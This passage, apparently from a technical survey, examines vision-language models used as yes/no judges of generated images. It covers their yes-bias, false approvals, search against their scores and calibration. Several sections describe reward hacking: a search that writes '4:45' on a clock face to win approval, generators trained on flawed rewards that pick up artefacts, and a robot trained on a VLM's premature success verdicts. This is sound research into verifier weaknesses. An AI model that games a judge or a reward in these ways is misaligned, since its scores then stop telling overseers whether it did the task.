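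Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Words Speak Louder than Images*, asked newer models to fill in a missing word, then used yes/no questions to test what they had recognised. One picture shows women playing soccer on a beach while men play volleyball, and the missing word is the sport the women are playing. When Gemma 3 4B kept the wrong word it had chosen from the text alone, it scored 87.5% on questions such as "Are the women playing soccer?" but 16.1% on those such as "Are the women playing volleyball?" Fang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise the right evidence and still fail to reject a misleading alternative. But the first kind of question calls for a yes and the second for a no, so a yes-bias would produce the same gap. Gemma scored 59.8% on the second kind when it had used the image to correct its word, so any such bias varied in strength.

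## How are yes/no questions used to score generated images, and how often do they approve wrongly?

POPE can score a model's answers because people have labelled its photographs. A newly generated image has no labels, only the prompt it came from. The usual solution is to turn the prompt into questions, have a VLM (the judge) answer them from the image, and use the answers to score the image.

### Turning a prompt into questions

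Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *TIFA*, had the language model GPT-3 list the elements of a prompt, such as objects, colours and activities, and write two questions about each. For "A photo of three dogs", the element "three" produces "are there three dogs?", with the options yes and no, and "how many dogs are there?", with the options one to four. A second language model answers the questions from the prompt alone, and the program drops any question on which the two models disagree. The judge then answers the remaining questions from the image:

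TIFA = answers that match the expected ones / all questions

Their benchmark has 4,081 prompts and 25,829 questions, two thirds of them with only two options.

Cho, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Davidsonian Scene Graph*, found two problems with such questions. "Is there a blue motorcycle?" asks about two things at once, so a no could mean a red motorcycle or none at all. Judges also contradicted themselves, answering that there was no motorcycle and then that it was blue. Their method, DSG, asks yes/no questions about one fact each and records which depend on which. If the answer to "is there a motorcycle?" is no, the program skips the question about its colour and gives no credit for it:

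DSG = questions answered yes whose parent questions also got a yes / all questions

In a manual check of 30 prompts, 96.5% of DSG's questions asked about a single fact, compared with 78.5% of TIFA's.

VQAScore, the method from *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, doesn't split the prompt at all:

VQAScore = P("Yes" | image, "Does this figure show '{text}'? Please answer yes or no.")

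The argument for this is that splitting a complicated prompt can lose its meaning. For "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily", DSG produced "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?" An image with the two moods swapped could get a yes to both. But a single number doesn't show which part of the prompt is missing from the image.

### When every right answer is yes

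DSG's questions, and the first of each pair in TIFA, ask about things the prompt requested, so the expected answer is almost always yes. The score on those questions is therefore essentially the fraction the judge answers yes to. A judge that always answers yes gets almost none of them wrong, whereas it gets half the questions wrong in POPE.

Take the prompt "a dinner table with a plate, a knife and a fork", which gives four questions, one each about the table, plate, knife and fork. If p is the share of these things that the image really contains, the average score is:

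expected score = p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR

| Image | Perfect judge | Judge that always says yes | Judge with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four objects | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| No fork | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| A giraffe in a field | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.35 |

The third judge still ranks the images correctly on average, but the gap between the complete table and the table without a fork shrinks from 0.25 to 0.15. If the co-occurrence prior makes a false yes especially likely for the fork, the gap shrinks further.

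Ross, Hall and colleagues (2024), in *What makes a good metric?*, point out that a short program that always prints "yes" could replace the judge and still get high scores. TIFA's multiple-choice questions give some protection against this. If the right answer to every two-option question is yes, a judge that always says yes to those and guesses among four options on the rest would score about 75%. However, Ross and colleagues note that the question writer also tends to put the right option first, so a program that always chose the first option would do well too.

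DSG's dependencies between questions don't correct a false yes, because DSG skips a question only after a no to the question it depends on. If the judge wrongly answers that the picture contains a motorcycle, the next question is still whether the motorcycle is blue, and a blue car in the picture might lead to a second false yes.

In *Visual question answering based evaluation metrics for text-to-image generation*, Miyamoto, Morita and Zhou (2024) told ChatGPT to write only questions whose answer is yes, so that the program could count the yeses. Their judge was able to answer no. In six examples where they changed one word of a photograph's caption, such as a white table to a brown one, the score fell from 1.00 to between 0.50 and 0.75. But these few photographs, mostly with the wrong colour in the caption, are weak evidence of how the judge would handle generated images with a missing object.

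Ross and colleagues ran a larger check, replacing each image with a random one from the dataset. The scores dropped sharply, so the judges are far from answering yes to everything. A random image is an easy case, though, because neither the object nor the scene suggests a yes. They also replaced the judge with a language model that received no image, and its scores came close to the original ones. A high score is therefore possible without looking at the image, though this doesn't show that the original judges ignored the images.

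A uniform yes-bias does less harm to VQAScore when the scores are used only to rank images. If the bias adds the same amount to the log-odds of yes for every image, all the scores rise but their order stays the same. This may be why VQAScore worked well on Winoground's photographs even with LLaVA-1.5 as the judge, which leaned strongly towards yes on them. The bias does matter when a program approves every image above a fixed score. The co-occurrence prior can change the order because it differs from image to image. For example, a fully laid table without a fork might outrank an otherwise bare table with a fork half hidden under a napkin.

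### Agreement with people

Researchers usually validate these scores by comparing them with human ratings. The common measure is Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the score and the people put the images in the same order and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Chen, Ross and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Language Models as Text-to-Image Model Evaluators*, compared many scores on the same 800 generated images, which people had rated from 1 to 5:

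| Score | Judge | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore (similarity of image and text vectors) | CLIP | 0.28 |
| TIFA | InstructBLIP | 0.46 |
| DSG | PaLI | 0.57 |
| Questions written and answered by one model | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.66 |
| VQAScore | CLIP-FlanT5 | 0.71 |
| VQAScore | Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.75 |

Better judges improve the results. Hu and colleagues had reported 0.60 for TIFA with a different judge, so the 0.46 depends partly on the judge used.

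The results also depend on the choice of images. Those 800 images came from five generators that date from 2022 or earlier, whose failures may be easier to spot. In *EvalMuse-40K*, Han, Fan and colleagues (2024) measured a correlation of 0.70 for VQAScore on the TIFA images but only 0.49 on their own images, which came from 20 mostly newer generators. In *ImagenWorld* (2026), the correlations between a VLM's ratings and people's ranged from 0.57 for the coherence of the content to 0.70 for relevance to the prompt, about as high as between one person and another. But the VLM was too lenient about visual defects such as unreadable text.

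Correlation with human ratings can't reveal this kind of leniency, because adding the same amount to every score leaves the correlation unchanged. The correlation also depends on what people were rating. *What Makes a Good Generated Image?* (Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson, 2025) asked people to compare pairs of generated images on several attributes. Overall preference correlated strongly with all of them except whether the requested objects were present. A judge could therefore match people's overall preferences well and still be poor at noticing missing objects.

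When Parthasarathy and colleagues asked GPT-4o about the objects directly, its ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.50 with people's. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was only 0.23. GPT-4o still agreed with people more on objects than on any other attribute. Kappa would probably be higher for yes/no answers, because the ratings used a five-point scale, and kappa normally counts even ratings one point apart as a disagreement.

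### Accuracy element by element

Han and colleagues' dataset is closer to a verifier's task. It has about 40,000 images generated from 4,000 prompts, and real users wrote half of the prompts. Three to six people checked each image and marked whether it matched each element of its prompt.

Judges that had not trained on this data classified about 62% to 68% of the elements correctly, depending on the model and the method. One of these methods asks each question in both a positive and a negative form. FGA-BLIP2, a smaller model that Han and colleagues trained on the human labels, classified about 77% correctly.

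These figures mean little without the share of elements that were really there, which is roughly the accuracy of a judge that always says yes:

| Type of element | Always yes | Always no | TIFA's method with Qwen2-VL | FGA-BLIP2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute | 70.6% | 29.4% | 71.8% | 80.8% |
| Colour | 63.6% | 36.4% | 71.8% | 68.2% |
| Object | 56.4% | 43.6% | 65.6% | 73.8% |
| Spatial relation | 50.7% | 49.3% | 57.8% | 72.8% |
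| Activity | 45.2% | 54.8% | 55.4% | 76.3% |
| Count | 28.3% | 71.7% | 56.7% | 79.7% |

Qwen2-VL was barely more accurate on attributes than always answering "yes" would be, and on counts it was 15 points less accurate than always answering "no". Its accuracy tended to be lower where more of the elements were missing. A yes-bias would produce this pattern, but counts and activities may also be harder to judge than colours.

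The table doesn't give the FPR, but it does limit what it could be. For objects:

accuracy = 0.564 × TPR + 0.436 × (1 − FPR)

Qwen2-VL's accuracy was 65.6%. If it approved 90% of the images that contained the object, it would also have approved about 66% of those that didn't. If it approved only 70% of the images that contained the object, it would have wrongly approved about 40% of the others. So it either approved a large share of the images that lacked the object or rejected a large share of those that contained it. Qwen2-VL is a 2024 model, and current ones are probably better.

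### False approvals of generated images

Most of the false positive rates in earlier sections, including those on POPE and DASH-B, come from tests on photographs and may not apply to generated images. Image generators produce half-formed objects that don't appear in photographs, and they leave out requested objects in characteristic ways.

*How Many Samples Is RL Worth?* (Bhatnagar, 2026) provides some of the most direct figures for generated images. It used 398 prompts asking for particular objects, counts, colours and positions, such as a green laptop to the left of a pink pizza. People judged two images for each prompt. A small VLM used VQAScore's question to pick one from 16 attempts by the generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. The other came from a version of the same generator trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded images that an object detector approved.

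Two automatic judges then checked the same images. One was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered yes/no and "how many" questions in the style of TIFA and DSG. The other was an object detector combined with fixed rules for counts, colours and positions.

| Images | Judge | Correct images approved (TPR) | Wrong images approved (FPR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picked from 16 by a VLM | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0% | 34.7% |
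| Picked from 16 by a VLM | Object detector | 78.9% | 13.6% |
| Picked from 16 by a VLM | Both must approve | 77.9% | 11.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | Qwen3-VL-8B | 95.0% | 18.8% |
| After reinforcement learning | Object detector | 89.7% | 9.4% |
| After reinforcement learning | Both must approve | 87.4% | 7.3% |

Qwen3-VL-8B approved nearly all the correct images of both kinds, but it also approved about 41 of the 118 picked images that people called wrong, a false positive rate of 34.7%. Two other VLM judges, one of them four times as large, made the same sort of mistake. If only 20% of the candidate images were correct, a false positive rate of 34.7% would mean that about 41% of the approved images were correct. With a false positive rate of 18.8%, 56% of them would be correct.

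An agreement figure alone would not have shown this. The published rates imply that Qwen3-VL-8B agreed with people on 86% of the picked images, with a kappa of about 0.65. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) presents almost the same numbers as support for using VLM judges. In that paper, Gemini-3-Pro agreed with people on 85.3% of 5,924 yes/no decisions about 800 generated images, with a kappa of 0.64. Gemini-3-Pro's FPR need not be as high as 35%. Assuming it answered yes as often as people did, its FPR would be about 25% if yes was the more common answer and about 10% if no was.

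The false approvals also changed which set of images scored higher. People judged the picked images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the retrained generator's images. Qwen3-VL-8B scored the picked images half a point higher, because it approved more of the wrong ones among them. The detector nearly doubled the gap that people found, because it rejected more of the correct picked images.

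Both of Qwen3-VL-8B's FPRs come from unusual sets of images. In one set, a VLM had already preferred each image to 15 others, which probably filtered out the mistakes that VLMs notice. The images in the other set came from a generator that had trained against a detector. Both rates also measure errors on whole prompts, so the wrong images include some that contain every object but in the wrong place. The FPR for unselected images that lack only one object, such as a fork, could be higher or lower.

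### Do judges neglect the image?

Some false approvals could happen because the judge relies on the text and barely uses the image. In *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing*, Zou, Sridhar and colleagues (2026) tested this on a different task, in which the judge sees an image, a question and two written answers and chooses the better answer. They measured how often the judge chose the answer that people preferred, with and without the image. On one benchmark, removing the image lowered GPT-4o's accuracy only from 66.5% to 65.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 66.9% to 64.9%. No judge they tested lost five percentage points or more on either of two benchmarks.

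They attribute this to informativeness bias, a preference for the more detailed answer even if the detail is false. In one example, the question is what a park is called. One answer correctly states that the image doesn't show a name, while the other gives a made-up name that is supposedly carved on a bench. The judge chose the made-up name, although it answered correctly when asked the question directly.

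To measure the bias, Zou and colleagues had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. They then compared each judge's accuracy when people preferred the more informative answer with its accuracy when they preferred the other one. The difference was 59.0 percentage points for GPT-4o and 40.6 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A preference for longer answers explains only part of this difference, which was still 44.6 points for GPT-4o after the researchers made the answers equally long.

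Removing the image had a small effect partly because people preferred the more informative answer in about two thirds of the benchmark's pairs, so a judge could often choose correctly from the text alone. The image mattered more in the remaining pairs, where the extra detail was misleading.

It is uncertain how far this applies to a verifier of generated images. Zou and colleagues' judges compared answers about existing images, and a judge answering "Is there a fork in the image?" cannot favor a longer answer. Ross and colleagues also found a sharp drop with random images, which shows that yes/no judges use the image to some extent. The gap between seeing and judging may still carry over, so a VLM that can tell that a fork is missing may approve the picture when it has to rate the whole image.

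### A correct yes to the wrong question

A judge can also answer every question correctly and still approve a bad image. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) studies prompts with figurative language, such as "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up." This prompt asks for an island. If the generator draws an actual dragon, the correct answer to a TIFA-style question such as "Is there a dragon?" is yes, so the mistake raises the score.

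The test set has 1,930 prompts containing figurative comparisons, in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic. Five image generators made images from 193 of them, and GPT-5.5 scored each image from 0 to 3 on four questions: whether the real subject is there, whether the object of the comparison stays out of the picture, whether the scene makes sense, and whether the figurative meaning comes across. For keeping the object of the comparison out, 57.9% of the images scored only 0 or 1, while more than 70% got full marks on each of the other three questions. GPT-5.5's combined scores, called V-Scores, had a correlation of 0.94 with the average ratings of 12 people, though on only 30 images.

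Ma and colleagues also scored 200 of the images with a TIFA-like method, using questions that GPT-5.5 wrote from the prompts. Of these images, 84% got full marks, and the correlation between this score and the V-Score was −0.04. The correlation was bound to be weak with so many images tied for the top score, so the 84% is more informative. GPT-Image-2 ranked first of the five generators on the TIFA-like score and fourth on the V-Score, but the ranking is uncertain because there were 40 prompts and the V-Scores were only a few points apart.

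Every prompt in this test was figurative, so the results don't show how often the problem arises in ordinary use. A more accurate judge wouldn't fix it, because the judge's "yes" is correct. The question writer would have to recognise the comparison and ask whether the image shows a dragon, with "no" as the expected answer.

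## What happens when a generator searches for a yes?

Suppose a verifier approves nine tenths of the right images and a quarter of the wrong ones. How well it works in a search for an acceptable image depends on how many wrong images it has to check, and on whether those are ordinary failures or images that a program selected because they score well.

### The share of approvals that are correct

Let p be the base rate, the share of candidate images that contain the requested object. A share p × TPR of all candidates contain the object and get a yes, and a share (1 − p) × FPR lack it and get a yes. So:

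share of approved images that are correct = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 7B had a TPR of 90.1%. Its FPR was 9.3% for random absent objects and 25.7% for absent objects that suit the scene. If a generator draws the fork in 10% of its attempts, 100 of 1,000 pictures have a fork, and a verifier with these rates approves 90 of them. At the higher FPR, it also approves 231 of the 900 pictures without a fork, so only 28% of its approvals are correct. At the lower FPR, it approves 84 of the 900, and 52% of its approvals are correct.

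| Base rate | Correct approvals, FPR 9.3% | Correct approvals, FPR 25.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 78% |
| 20% | 71% | 47% |
| 10% | 52% | 28% |
| 2% | 17% | 7% |

The formula is easier to reason about when written in odds:

odds that an approved image is correct = p / (1 − p) × TPR / FPR

A yes multiplies the odds that the object is present by TPR/FPR, which is 9.7 at the lower FPR and 3.5 at the higher one. At a base rate of 10%, those odds start at 1 to 9. For 90% of approvals to be correct, a yes would have to multiply them by 81, which requires an FPR of about 1.1% at the same TPR. People also need a verifier most when base rates are low, since nobody has to check for a fork that the generator nearly always draws.

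### Sampling until a yes

The simplest search generates images one at a time and submits the first that gets a yes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the chance of submitting a correct answer within N attempts. If s is the share of all candidates that the verifier approves (the denominator of the first formula), then:

chance of success = (p·TPR / s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

The second bracket is the chance that the verifier approves anything. It approaches 1 as N grows, so the chance of success can't rise above the share of approvals that are correct. In the example with the higher FPR, the chance of success rises from 9% with one attempt to 22% with four and 28% with 16, where it levels off. The chance that at least one of 16 pictures contains a fork is 81%, but the program tends to stop before reaching one, because the verifier gives its first yes after about three pictures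 on average. Something similar happens with text. In one of Iyengar's examples, a small language model produced a correct answer to a maths problem somewhere among thousands of attempts 98% of the time, but its most common answer was right only about 43% of the time.

These formulas assume that every picture is an independent draw with the same chance of containing the fork, and that the verifier has the same error rates on every picture. Neither assumption holds for real prompts. For a dinner table, the relevant FPR is probably the one for objects that suit the scene, and the generator may leave out the fork in much the same way each time.

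A yes that follows several rejections is especially doubtful when some prompts are harder for the generator than others. Suppose the generator draws the object 38% of the time for half of the prompts and 2% of the time for the rest, an average of 20%. At an FPR of 25.7%, a yes on the first attempt is right 47% of the time. A yes after five rejections is right only 20% of the time, because the prompt is then probably one of the hard ones. If the program samples every prompt until it gets a yes, about 37% of the submitted pictures contain the object, whereas the formula predicts 47% when given the average base rate.

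Studies of text models have found this pattern. In *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), people re-checked maths solutions that an automatic verifier had accepted, and a larger share were wrong for problems that had taken more attempts. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) reports that models solve easy programming tasks within a few attempts, and false positives become more likely on the hard ones that remain. If a false positive does enough harm compared with the benefit of a correct answer, the best number of attempts is zero.

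### Asking the same question again

A second answer about the same picture is not independent of the first, since the picture and the model are the same. If it were, requiring two yeses would multiply the odds that an approval is correct by 3.5 twice instead of once, raising the share of correct approvals from 28% to 58%.

When a model answers without first writing out any reasoning, each sampled answer is yes with probability p(yes). For the table without a fork where p(yes) was 0.62, one sampled answer is yes 62% of the time, and the majority of nine is yes 77% of the time. With more votes, the majority settles on yes, which the program could have read from the score without sampling.

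Models that reason first can vary more between calls, but their errors still recur. *From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) measured how consistently models repeat their reports of objects, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect repetition. Consistency for false reports ranged from 0.23 to 0.93. When models had to click on a target, a second call to GPT-6.1 repeated 83% of its errors. When the second call went to a different model, the two chose the same wrong point in only 39% of errors. On questions about videos, *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a majority vote over three runs of Gemini scored 77.4%, slightly below the 78.5% of a single call.

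More votes can even lower the share of approvals that are correct. Iyengar shows that this happens when extra votes raise the acceptance rate of wrong candidates by a larger factor than that of right ones. On a set of maths problems, going from one vote to nine raised the acceptance rate from 50.7% to 53.4% for wrong answers (a relative increase of 5.2%) and from 93.1% to 95.5% for right ones (2.6%). On a set of science questions, the same change cut the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the results. Each vote came from a judge picked at random from eight models, so votes from a single model would probably have agreed even more.

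### Keeping the highest score

Another search generates N images and submits the one with the highest p(yes). This uses more of the verifier's information than a yes alone, and it can work much better. If the scores followed the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, nearly all the highest scores would go to pictures with a fork, and a large N would make the search almost perfect.

The trouble is that the result depends entirely on the top of the score range, which ordinary tests hardly measure. Suppose 10% of the generator's pictures contain a fork, and another 1% contain a fork-like spoon that the verifier misreads so badly that it scores above any real fork. All other pictures score lower. The search succeeds if the N pictures include at least one fork and no such spoon:

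chance of success = 0.99^N − 0.89^N

| Number of images (N) | Chance that the submitted image has a fork |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 16 | 70% |
| 64 | 53% |
| 256 | 8% |

If the verifier approves only the forks and the misread spoons, its false positive rate (FPR) is just 1.1%. Sampling until a yes would give a correct picture 91% of the time. With the same generator and verifier, keeping the highest-scoring of 256 images gives a correct picture 8% of the time. The FPR measures how often wrong images get a yes, but best-of-256 search also depends on how high those images score.

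Those numbers are invented, but Iyengar found that choosing by real scores can help or hurt. On the maths problems, the answer with the highest combined score from many automatic judges was right 86% to 93% of the time, compared with about 81% for a choice among accepted answers. On the science questions, the highest-scoring answer was right about 43% of the time, and a single yes/no check did better, at 46% to 49%.

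### Following the score's gradient

Both of these searches choose among pictures that the generator would have produced anyway. A program can instead use the gradient of the score to change the picture in the direction that raises p(yes) fastest. *Dual-Process Image Generation* (2025) applies the same idea to the generator itself. It gives a VLM a generated image and a yes/no question, then uses the gradient of the answer to adjust a small set of weights added to the generator, so the change carries over to later images. Reinforcement learning needs no gradient from the VLM, because it scores many images and adjusts the generator to produce more of the kinds that score high.

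In the additive model of the answer, changing the picture can raise v (the visual evidence for the fork) or c (the co-occurrence prior) but not b (the fixed preference for yes). A uniform yes-bias therefore doesn't affect which pictures score higher, and it matters mainly when the program stops at the first yes. The co-occurrence prior can affect the ranking, because adding a second knife or a neater napkin may raise the score. If that is easier than drawing a fork, the search may do that instead. A metallic smear that resembles a fork would also raise the score, by increasing v.

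A search can find images that get a yes without containing the object. DASH used PaliGemma's gradients to find images for which the model answered yes but an object detector did not find the object. However, its objective explicitly penalised the object's presence. An ordinary search has no such penalty and may well produce an image that contains the object, so DASH's result doesn't show how often an ordinary search goes wrong.

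The formula for correct approvals still holds for these searches if p, TPR and FPR describe the images the search produces. The search raises p when it succeeds and raises the FPR when it exploits a weakness in the verifier. Neither value can be measured on photographs or on images from before the search. Changing the generator can be enough to change the FPR. Iyengar compared programs by 17 language models that had not been optimised against the tests that checked them. About 1.5% of the wrong programs by Vicuna-7B passed, compared with 31% of those by GPT-4o, a much more capable model.

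### The clock that says 4:45

One of the clearest examples of an image search going wrong involves a clock. Sabour, Albergo and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling of Diffusions with Flow Maps*, worked with a generator that starts from random noise and removes it gradually. A judge can't say much about an image that is still mostly noise, so they used a flow map, a network that jumps from any stage of the process to a finished picture in one or a few steps. The search then works like this:

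1. At each stage, the program uses the flow map to predict the finished picture for every candidate.
2. A VLM answers a yes/no question about each predicted picture, and the score is p(yes).
3. The program follows the gradient back to the unfinished image and shifts it towards a higher score.
4. At intervals, it keeps the best candidates, copies them and discards the rest.

The prompt was for an analogue clock showing exactly 4:45, which the generator couldn't reliably draw without the search. The judge was asked, "Is the analog clock showing 4:45?" The search produced an image with "4:45" written on the clock's face, which got a high score although the hands didn't show that time. Sabour and colleagues don't name the judge for this example, but it was probably Skywork-VL Reward, which they used for questions about single images.

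Sabour and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was a longer question that explicitly ruled out the cheats, which worked when there were only a few to exclude. With four or more conditions, it became unreliable, and the search got stuck on images that small changes could no longer improve. The second was to ask several simpler questions and add up their scores. For the clock, these asked whether the hour hand pointed between 4 and 5, whether the minute hand pointed at 9, and whether the second hand pointed at 12. This took more computation but was more robust, and it produced clocks with the right time. They give examples but no success rates, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

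Adding up scores can also favor a picture that lacks one of the requested objects. Suppose three questions are about a plate, a knife and a fork. A picture with scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.10 has a total of 2.0, which beats the 1.8 for a picture that scores 0.60 on each. The search could then choose a clear plate and knife without a fork over a blurry picture of all three. Multiplying the scores would reverse the order, but it would give the search very little guidance while any one score is near zero.

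The clock failure differs from object hallucination because the text really was on the clock's face, and a clock with "4:45" written on it arguably does show 4:45. It is closer to the failure of the judge that correctly reports a dragon when the prompt only compared an island to one. Better questions can fix that kind of failure, but "Is there a fork in the image?" is already clear, and rewording it won't necessarily stop a model from inferring the fork from a knife and plate. In both the clock and fork errors, the judge relies on a cue that usually accompanies the thing requested. Printed digits usually give the time, and knives usually lie near forks. The search receives only the score, so it has no basis for favoring the real thing over the cue.

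*Dual-Process Image Generation* reports similar unintended results. In one, a red line at the bottom of the picture showed how thick a cartoon's lines should be, and the generator also turned the cartoon's lines red. In another, the generator raised the ground level sharply to get the desired answer to a question about which of two marked points was farther away.

### Training on an imperfect reward

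When a generator trains on a flawed score, it can pick up the flaw as a general habit. This is called reward hacking, meaning that the score rises while the quality it should measure falls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied it by training two sizes of the image generator Janus-Pro for about 3,000 steps on different rewards:

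- HPS, a model that predicts which images people will prefer.
- Grounding DINO, an object detector that checks for the requested objects.
- ORM, a VLM fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- HPS and Grounding DINO together.

During training, they also tracked scores that the generator was not trained on. Each reward mostly improved its own score and closely related ones. With HPS, the images became vivid and oversaturated and matched their prompts less well, and the scores began to collapse after about 1,200 steps. With the detector or ORM, the images matched their prompts better, but the scenes became simpler and scored lower for appearance. VQAScore did not rise consistently under any of the rewards.

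Structural artefacts appeared under every reward, including bent tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the rewards didn't prevent them, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, one with artefacts and one without. They counted how often each score favoured the clean image, with a tie counting as half:

| Score | Favoured clean image | Tie | Favoured flawed image | Accuracy |
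|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPS | 108 | 0 | 94 | 53% |
| Grounding DINO | 46 | 143 | 13 | 58% |
| ORM | 39 | 149 | 14 | 56% |
| ArtifactReward | 161 | 2 | 39 | 80% |

ORM usually gave both images the same score. A tie pushes the generator neither towards artefacts nor away from them, so any change that raises the score can also introduce artefacts without a penalty.

Hong and colleagues propose ArtifactReward as the remedy. It prompts Qwen2.5-VL-7B to judge whether the image contains unrealistic artefacts and uses the probability of "no" as the reward. A program refined the wording of the question on about 200 labelled images. If those images came from the same pairs as the test, the 80% is optimistic. Because the good answer is "no", a yes-bias would make this judge too strict instead of too lenient.

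They then used ArtifactReward alongside each of the other rewards and tested the generators on a benchmark called WISE, in which GPT-4o scores images mainly for consistency with the prompt and partly for realism and appearance:

| Training reward | 1B model | 1B, with ArtifactReward | 7B model | 7B, with ArtifactReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.278 | | 0.469 | |
| HPS | 0.359 | 0.380 | 0.451 | 0.488 |
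| Grounding DINO | 0.329 | 0.382 | 0.469 | 0.494 |
| ORM | 0.370 | 0.396 | 0.485 | 0.512 |
| HPS and Grounding DINO | 0.379 | 0.401 | 0.516 | 0.523 |

ArtifactReward helped in every case, mostly by improving realism, though it usually made the images slightly less attractive. But the flawed rewards also raised the smaller generator's scores on their own. HPS alone lowered the score of the 7-billion-parameter version, which started from a higher level. A weak generator apparently has more to gain from an imperfect reward before the flaws outweigh the improvement.

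A robotics experiment comes closer than any of these rewards to using a simple yes or no from an ordinary VLM. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to assemble a nut. The only reward was a VLM's verdict on whether the robot had succeeded. The reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. The VLM often reported success too early, for example when the robot had only picked up the nut.

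Their remedy was to rewrite the VLM's instructions before training the robot, using a few recorded demonstrations. A second VLM proposed new wordings, and a program kept those that increased:

(1 − FPR) + 0.01 × TPR

This gives false approvals a hundred times the weight of missed successes, which makes sense because a policy can repeat any action that gets an undeserved "yes", while a missed success only slows learning. But instructions that always lead to a "no" still score 1.00 out of a possible 1.01, so the search can get stuck on them. Gumbsch and colleagues therefore ran the process several times and kept the best result. With the new instructions, robots learned better in simulation, and the method also worked on a real robot that had to put a lid on a pot.

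### Are yes-bias and co-occurrence to blame?

There is little direct evidence that yes-bias and object hallucination cause these failures. The clock example involved printed text, and Hong and colleagues studied artefacts, not missing objects. The image of the robot holding a nut is similar to a suggestive image, because picking up a nut usually comes before fitting it, but Gumbsch and colleagues didn't separate that expectation from a general preference for reporting success. None of these studies reports a test with unrelated objects or reversed questions that could distinguish the two.

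In Bhatnagar's figures for generated images, Qwen3-VL-8B's FPR was nearly twice as high on images picked by another VLM as on images from a generator trained against an object detector. This would be expected if VLMs share weaknesses and picking by a VLM's score favors images that trigger them. But the two sets came from different versions of the generator, so other differences could also explain the gap. A search would probably exploit the co-occurrence prior when the object is hard to draw, since the prior is large in many models and changes with the picture, but nobody has measured how often this happens.

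### Search also improves images

Searching against a VLM judge often produces better images by other measures. Sabour and colleagues tested this on UniGenBench++, a set of 600 prompts, using Skywork-VL Reward to guide the search and a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-72B to score the results. The generator FLUX.1-dev scored 61.8% without any search. Keeping the best of eight images raised this to 65.4%, and keeping the best of 256 raised it to 73.8%. Following the gradient with a flow map reached 75.6% with less computation. The average score was still rising at 256 images, with no sign up to that point of the decline in the invented spoon example.

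*Dual-Process Image Generation* used a benchmark of commonsense details, such as whether a pen in a glass of water looks bent. Training the generator against the VLM Idefics2 raised the share of correct images from 24.4% to 44.5%, as judged by GPT-4o. When the prompts already described the expected details, the share still rose from 50.7% to 62.0%.

In both studies, the separate evaluator was another VLM, which may accept some of the same wrong images as the VLM that guided the search. In the second study, GPT-4o also wrote the questions that Idefics2 answered during training, so the evaluation wasn't fully independent. Sabour and colleagues ran another test in which an object detector checked the results, and the generator's accuracy on two-object prompts rose from 72% to 97%. The detector is less likely to share a VLM's expectations about which objects belong together, but scores from models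 of human preference and image-text match guided the search in that test, not a VLM's yes answers.

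## Can calibration remove the bias?

Calibration can remove a fixed preference for yes, but it can't remove the co-occurrence prior, which differs from picture to picture. Calibration can mean several adjustments to the log-odds of yes. Rescaling makes the verifier's probabilities match how often it is right. Moving the threshold changes the score at which the program accepts a yes. Prior subtraction removes the bias that the model shows on an uninformative input, such as a blank image.

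### Making the probabilities honest

A judge is calibrated if about 90% of the judgements it makes with 90% confidence are correct, and likewise at every other level of confidence. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025) point out in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles* that calibration lets a program accept the confident judgements and send the doubtful ones to a person.

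Two common methods learn a correction from images whose answers are known. With L for the log-odds of yes:

temperature scaling: L / T

Platt scaling: a × L + k

For the dinner table without a fork, L was 0.5 and p(yes) was 0.62. A temperature T of 2 halves L to 0.25 and lowers p(yes) to 0.56, so the answer is still yes. Temperature scaling never moves p(yes) across one half, so it can't change an answer at the usual threshold. Platt scaling can, because it adds k to every L. With a = 1 and k = −1, L becomes −0.5 and the answer changes to no.

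Neither method changes how the verifier ranks the images (as long as T and a are positive), so neither makes it better at distinguishing tables with forks from tables without them. A verifier that gives every image a 10% chance of containing a fork is perfectly calibrated if 10% of them do, but its scores are useless for identifying which ones.

The correction also depends on the base rate. If the developers fit it on a balanced set and the generator then draws the fork in only 10% of its attempts, every log-odds should fall by another 2.2. A calibrated probability of 80% on the balanced set would then become 31%.

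### What a stricter threshold costs

Raising the threshold has the same effect as subtracting a constant from every score. It can cancel b, the fixed preference for yes, and it can compensate for a high average co-occurrence prior by requiring more evidence from every picture. But a higher threshold also makes the verifier reject more pictures that contain the object.

At a base rate of 10%, the TPR must be 81 times the FPR for 90% of approvals to be correct. LLaVA-1.5 7B had a d′ of about 1.94 on POPE's adversarial questions. If the scores follow the two equal bell curves of signal detection theory, the required threshold is the one at which:

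z(TPR) − z(FPR) = 1.94 and TPR = 81 × FPR

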